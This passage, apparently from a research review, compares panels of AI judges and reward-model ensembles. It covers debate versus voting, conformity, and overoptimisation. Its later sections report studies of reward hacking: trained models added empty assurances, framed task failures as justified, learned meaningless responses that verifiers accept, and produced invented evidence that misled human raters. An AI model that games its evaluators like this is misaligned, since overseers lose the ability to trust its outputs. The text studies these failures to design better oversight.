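Two later comparisons also favour voting over discussion. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best three-judge vote was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Every version of debate did between 0.69% and 3.29% worse than its strongest judge. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) compared ways of producing an answer, which three AI judges scored out of 10. Voting averaged 8.9, a single model 8.8, structured discussion 8.3 and unstructured debate 7.5. That comparison used only four outputs per method, but all three judges scored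 structured discussion higher than unstructured debate.

### Conformity and false agreement

AI judges often resolve disagreements by joining the majority. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using panels that first read a written debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers had given some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. Every panel was split by a single vote, and the true belief was in the majority half the time, so the design itself leads to accuracy near 50%.

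In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their verdict during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the instructions required a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges changed their verdict, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without a required consensus, minority judges gave up a correct verdict 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time, although those who were right had reported more confidence.

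Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that some groups of small models came to rate common myths as likely true after their members shared how confident they were. The October 2026 study used eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. It measured how likely each model rated a claim to be true, then showed it another member's stated confidence and measured again. The 45 claims included 15 popular falsehoods, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory.

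Unlike the judges in the urn model, these models did not keep the same average belief, and many drifted in one direction with each exchange. A rise of only two percentage points per round would take a group from 40% average confidence to certainty in 30 rounds. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000, and four of the eight models usually ended up confident in the false claims. The two smallest models drifted upwards about as much on false claims as on true ones, so they were agreeing with each other without weighing the evidence.

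Real groups of 12 showed the same pattern. Groups of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with an average confidence of 73% in false claims, compared with 14% for groups of Llama 3.1-8B. Changing the model moved final confidence by up to 82 percentage points, while changing who could talk to whom moved it by at most 11. Size wasn't the deciding factor, since a smaller Qwen model rejected the false claims that the 7-billion-parameter one accepted.

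In some simulations, Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of members at 95% confidence in the claim, whether or not it was true. This moved the average by at most 15 points. The fixed members mostly prevented agreement instead of persuading the others. Because the fixed members believed the false claims too, the simulations don't test whether a few firm sceptics could stop a group from accepting a myth.

These models exchanged only their stated confidence, not arguments or new evidence, and the real groups discussed only two false claims. The study is therefore more informative about the influence of other members' opinions than about the effect of their reasons. It still suggests testing, as a simple precaution, how a model's confidence in known falsehoods changes when it receives responses from copies of itself. Agreement among copies that fail this test is very weak evidence that they are right.

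### Where discussion has improved verdicts

Several studies have found that discussion among AI judges helps. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, report that debate was more accurate than majority voting on both text and image tasks. Their judges refine their answers together, and a statistical test stops the debate once the pattern of agreement has settled. Stopping early saves money and may also avoid some of the later rounds in which other debates have lost accuracy. This study is the most direct evidence against the view that all of the benefit comes from voting, because it compares debate with a vote among judges.

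Other favourable results come from an easier comparison, with a single judge, which can't separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of having several judges. Yu describes ChatEval, an early system whose judges had different roles, such as critic or member of the public. Its correlation with human judgments was roughly 10% to 16% higher than a single judge's. *M-MAD* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports significant advances from using debate to judge machine translations.

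Using different models seems to matter more. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models gave each other feedback once on questions about cultural norms. After the exchange, each model was more accurate than a single model in 19 of 21 settings, with an average gain of 7.05%. The two models may know different things about a culture, which would make the task a little like a hidden profile. A larger model settled their disagreements, but the gain didn't depend on it because it was in the two models' own answers.

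Carro and colleagues provide a more direct test of diversity. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but did not help panels of seven identical judges (50.9% before, 48.1% after). In the diverse panels, minority judges corrected a wrong verdict 27.8% of the time and gave up a correct one 11.1% of the time. Among identical judges, those in the minority gave up correct verdicts more often than they corrected wrong ones. The researchers had also given the diverse judges different personal backgrounds, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

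The gain from discussion is also relative to the average panel member. Carro and colleagues tested votes only among identical judges, so a vote among the seven diverse judges might have matched or beaten their discussion. The human participants averaged 63.0% after reading the debates and 62.2% after talking about them, which suggests that the discussion didn't help them.

A strong final judge can also help. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) describes debates in which such a judge weighed the arguments, with a majority vote as a fallback. This often improved accuracy for small models, but the gain shrank on legal questions, on multi-step reasoning and in debates between stronger models. Much of the benefit may have come from the judge's own ability, so a developer who can use that judge should first test it alone.

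### When judges should see each other's reasons

Judges can gain the most from each other's reasons when they have seen different evidence. Suppose an AI agent's log is too long for one judge, so three judges read a third each, as the three reviewers of the charity's donor records did. A vote would throw away most of what they found. Each judge should first write down its findings as fully as possible, including ones that seem minor, and then judge the combined list. If the whole log fits into one model's input, giving one judge everything is simpler, since even good discussion procedures on HiddenBench were mostly attempts to recover information that judge would already have.

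Judges who have read the same material should give separate verdicts before any discussion. If they agree, discussion has little to correct, and checking a random sample of the agreed cases is a better way to find shared mistakes. If they disagree, a judge from another model family can read their verdicts and reasons, or the panel can discuss the case without having to reach a consensus. The most useful reasons to pass on are ones another judge can verify, such as a quotation or a failed test.

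Asking for a first verdict may be risky when judges hold different evidence, because people who state a preference early find it harder to change. With AI judges, a developer could avoid this by recording one copy's verdict, then giving the pooled findings to a fresh copy that hasn't seen that verdict. This would keep a record of the separate opinions without putting them into the discussion, though none of these studies tested it.

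The record is especially important under the unanimity rule, because discussion can remove the objection that the rule is meant to protect. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three, about a quarter of the judges who were correct but in the minority dropped their objection during discussion. An objection should therefore stand until somebody has checked the reason for it, even if the judge that raised it later drops it. On outputs with known flaws, the developer can also compare first and final verdicts to count how many mistakes the discussion corrected and how many it introduced.

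## Outputs trained or selected to win the evaluators' approval

Most of the panels described so far judged outputs that nobody had optimised to please them. Developers also use evaluators to improve a model. They may generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n, or train the model to produce more of what the evaluators reward. Either way, scores can rise without quality improving, a problem researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. Panels have usually reduced this problem, but training can still teach a model to exploit mistakes that the panel's members share.

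Evaluators' accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence that they will be accurate on outputs trained or selected to win their approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) has to be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will explore, as well as on the examples people have already labelled.

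### How selection finds shared mistakes

Suppose three judges score answers to a medical question out of 10, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest average.

| Answer | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong, with an invented citation | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Wrong, but long and confident | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

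Judge 1 alone would choose the answer with the invented citation. The panel avoids that mistake because the other two judges' scores lower that answer's average. But it chooses the long, confident answer that all three overrate. Using the lowest of the three scores instead of the average would lead to the same choice.

If only 1% of ordinary answers have a flaw that fools all three judges, the flaw will barely affect the results of a test on ordinary answers. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 candidates has the flaw, and with 500 candidates the chance is over 99%. A search for the answer the judges rate highest will then select a flawed one.

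*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Suppose true quality and each judge's error both have a standard deviation of 1 across answers, and half the variance of the errors is shared. If quality and both parts of the error are normally distributed, each contributes to the winning score, on average, in proportion to its share of the variance in scores. The table shows the average result of choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers, where a typical answer has a quality of 0.

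| Who scores the answers | Winning score | True quality | Shared error | Judges' own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average of three | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Average of an unlimited panel | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0 |

The panel chooses better answers than one judge, though still worse than the 2.51 a perfect judge would achieve. The shared error in the chosen answer grows slightly as the panel gets larger, because when the scores contain less private error, the choice depends more on everything else in them, including the shared error.

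In this simple model, searching through more answers never reduces the quality of the chosen one. In real searches it can, if very large scoring errors are more common than very large differences in quality, because the highest scores then come mostly from errors.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores and disagreements can't reveal a shared error without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. Low disagreement among the judges is therefore poor evidence that an optimised output is good.

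They also tested panels of up to five judges on 120 maths problems. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem and got at least one right on 44 of them. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a right answer on 12 problems. Using only the judge that had looked best on separate problems gave nine, and ranking answers by the lowest of their five scores gave 13. These differences are too small to favour any of the rules. The five-judge panel's accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average single judge's, and the panel overrated its chosen answers less.

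### What early ensembles of reward models achieved

The main experiments on reward-model panels, usually called ensembles, date from 2023. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models to imitate a much larger one, which stood in for human judgment. The five shared a base model and training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order in which each model saw the examples. In some experiments, the researchers also reversed 25% of the training labels to simulate disagreement between human raters.

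The three rules for combining the five scores were the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score again works much like the unanimity rule. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved final quality over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With noisy labels, however, choosing the answer with the highest average score eventually gave worse answers as the number of candidates grew. The other two rules avoided this in best-of-n selection. When Coste and colleagues instead trained a model on the rewards, those rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

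In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models, each with a different random seed and therefore a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size. This let them compare five reward models from one pretrained model with five that each came from a different pretrained model.

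One task was to summarise Reddit posts. The largest reward models in the experiment chose the best of 64 summaries, and the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred that summary to an unselected one.

| Who chose the summary | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Five reward models, separately pretrained | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Five reward models, same pretraining | 87.3% | 86.8% |
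| One reward model, on average | 85.3% | – |

Averaging did slightly better than taking the lowest score, unlike in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiments. More cautious rules were slightly ahead on this task only with smaller reward models. Such rules may be most useful when each member is unreliable on its own.

Separate pretraining probably helped because reward models with the same pretraining give similar scores to unfamiliar outputs. All 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary examples, so testing on those could not have shown the difference. But when one model chose the best of 64 summaries, models that shared its pretraining repeated more of its errors. On average, they scored the improvement at 89% of the choosing model's own estimate, while separately pretrained models scored it at 76%.

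Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the ensemble's rewards, about half of its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made factual errors easy to avoid. The individual reward models favoured these changes too, so averaging their scores did not prevent them.

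The two papers may differ partly because they defined quality differently. Coste and colleagues treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so an answer full of lists would have counted as an improvement if that model and the five small ones all overrated lists. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs themselves and compared them with what people had preferred.

### Training against several AI judges

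Later work mostly confirms the 2023 findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble reduces reward hacking when its members' errors are unbiased, but notes that members built on the same base model may converge on the same flawed preferences. Developers can now build panels from different companies' models, which were pretrained separately, but these judges still make many of the same mistakes on ordinary items.

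Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested such a panel. They trained a small model on school maths problems and rewarded it when evaluators, who weren't shown the right answer, judged its answer correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy fell sharply although the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and add empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

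The researchers then added three evaluators from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. Most of the evaluators accepted the same empty arguments.

The rule for combining verdicts was fairly strict because it averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities. If three evaluators are 99% sure that an answer is correct and the fourth is 1% sure, the answer gets about the same reward as if all four were 31% sure, whereas an ordinary average would be 74.5%. It is therefore hard to blame the collapse on ignored objections.

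In these experiments, giving the evaluators the right answers to a small share of the problems worked much better than adding three more evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when they had the answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they had 1%. However, all the evaluators were small, and one was the model in training, so accuracy might have held up longer with a panel of strong outside judges.

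A model can also learn to fool judges that took no part in its training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train other models. When the small judges didn't reason before scoring, the scores they gave kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall. Adding gpt-oss-120b to the panel could have exposed that problem.

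When the small judges reasoned before scoring, gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models high scores too. But the researchers found that these models had learned to present their failure to do the task as justified. GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training, preferred one small model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A panel of all three judges would probably have approved these outputs. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, though, so an unrelated judge might have objected.

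*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar behaviour in earlier work, where models added long evaluations of their own answers to persuade judges that scored them against detailed criteria. Such criteria specify what a judge should look for, but the judge can still accept a false claim that the answer meets them.

### Which judges training exploits

Choosing the most accurate judges may not prevent a model from learning to exploit them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model separately against each of seven judges that checked maths answers. They first taught the model to produce some meaningless responses that judges sometimes accept, then observed which ones it learned to exploit. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a worse predictor of exploitation than guessing. In one comparison on hard problems, the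 model learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

A better predictor combines the model's habits with the judge's weaknesses:

exposure = how often the model produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Lyu and colleagues calculated each pattern's exposure before training. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six of those runs. Doubling exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation appeared.

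They didn't test panels, but the formula suggests how the aggregation rule matters. One meaningless response got past one judge on 63% of problems and another on 13%. Under a unanimity rule, a panel of those two could accept it on at most 13%, so exploitation should take about five times as long to appear as with the weaker judge alone, and might not appear before training ends. A third judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Adding this judge would make these patterns almost useless to the model under the unanimity rule, but under majority vote the other two could outvote it.

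That protection covers only patterns somebody has thought to test. The experiment also made exploitation easier by teaching the model those patterns first, and three runs without this step showed no exploitation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which weakness a model will find first than about how often a model finds one in ordinary training.

### Wrong answers that convince people

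Human raters are vulnerable too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, then asked people to judge the outputs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could write their own tests for it.

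Training increased approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, with little or no improvement in correctness. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that in one question-answering experiment, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8 points. Wrong answers became more persuasive, with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that raters wrote.

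Wen and colleagues collected verdicts from individuals, so they didn't measure how a panel would have performed. The table gives estimates for a panel of three, calculated from the share of wrong outputs that individuals accepted before and after training. These estimates assume that the raters err independently.

| Task | One rater | Majority of three | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 36.6% → 72.0% | 6.9% → 27.6% |
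| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 45.1% → 78.7% | 10.2% → 34.6% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 21.1% → 46.9% | 2.6% → 11.0% |

Before training, a majority vote would have reduced the number of wrong outputs accepted on all three tasks. After training, it would have increased that number on both sets of questions and barely changed it for the programs. Testing the voting panel on the original model's answers would not have revealed this change.

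The unanimity rule would still have helped, but it would have let through about three to four times as many wrong outputs as before training. These figures are optimistic because the same invented statistic could convince all three raters. The rule would also still produce its usual false alarms.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the raters on the two sets of questions and for 90% on the programs, so the problem was not confined to a few gullible raters whom others could have outvoted. Raters did not make less effort either. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

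More raters of the same kind would therefore probably have helped little, unless one objection was enough to reject an output. Different checks seem more promising. The programming raters tended to write a few simple tests, while the full test sets averaged 34 tests per program. A rater who tried unusually large inputs could have found errors that several others missed and shown them the failure. For the passages, three people with no time limit had been enough to settle some of the correct answers, so one rater with nine minutes might do better than three raters with three minutes each, though Wen and colleagues didn't test that.

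Later work supports their main finding. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on approval raised the share of responses with a perfect rating above 80%. The training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements). An evaluator who checks each sentence separately could easily miss paltering.

Adding raters also helps little when their inconsistencies lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found this pattern in two datasets of human ratings (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful. Recruiting more raters in the same way would make the majority's verdict more stable, but not necessarily more accurate.

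### Several AI judges against deliberate deception

Published tests that compare one AI judge with several on deceptive outputs are hard to find. Kohli measured the errors AI judges shared on ordinary language questions and response comparisons, not lies. Shi and colleagues tested Sonnet and Gemini on deceptive messages, but reported each model's accuracy separately and combined the models only with people. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study discussed debates in which one side defended a false statement, but they could read an opposing argument, which an evaluator of a single deceptive output usually can't.

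We therefore don't know how much a panel of AI judges improves detection of deliberate deception. The training experiments give some reason for caution, but a model that learns to exploit its judges is not necessarily trying to deceive them, and we don't know whether judges share the same blind spots in both cases.

A method that catches one kind of misleading output may not catch another. Earlier researchers built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it identified deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on the model they had trained to win evaluators' approval, it did little better than guessing. A panel that catches lies a model was told to write could likewise miss errors that training has made persuasive.

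A direct test would need outputs trained to win the evaluators' approval, outputs selected to win it, and honest outputs. Researchers should report detection and false-alarm rates for each judge and for the panel, and compare the panel with a single judge given the same budget. To find out whether an advantage lasts, they would also have to train one model against the single judge and another against the panel, then check both models' outputs against evidence that neither the judge nor the panel had seen.
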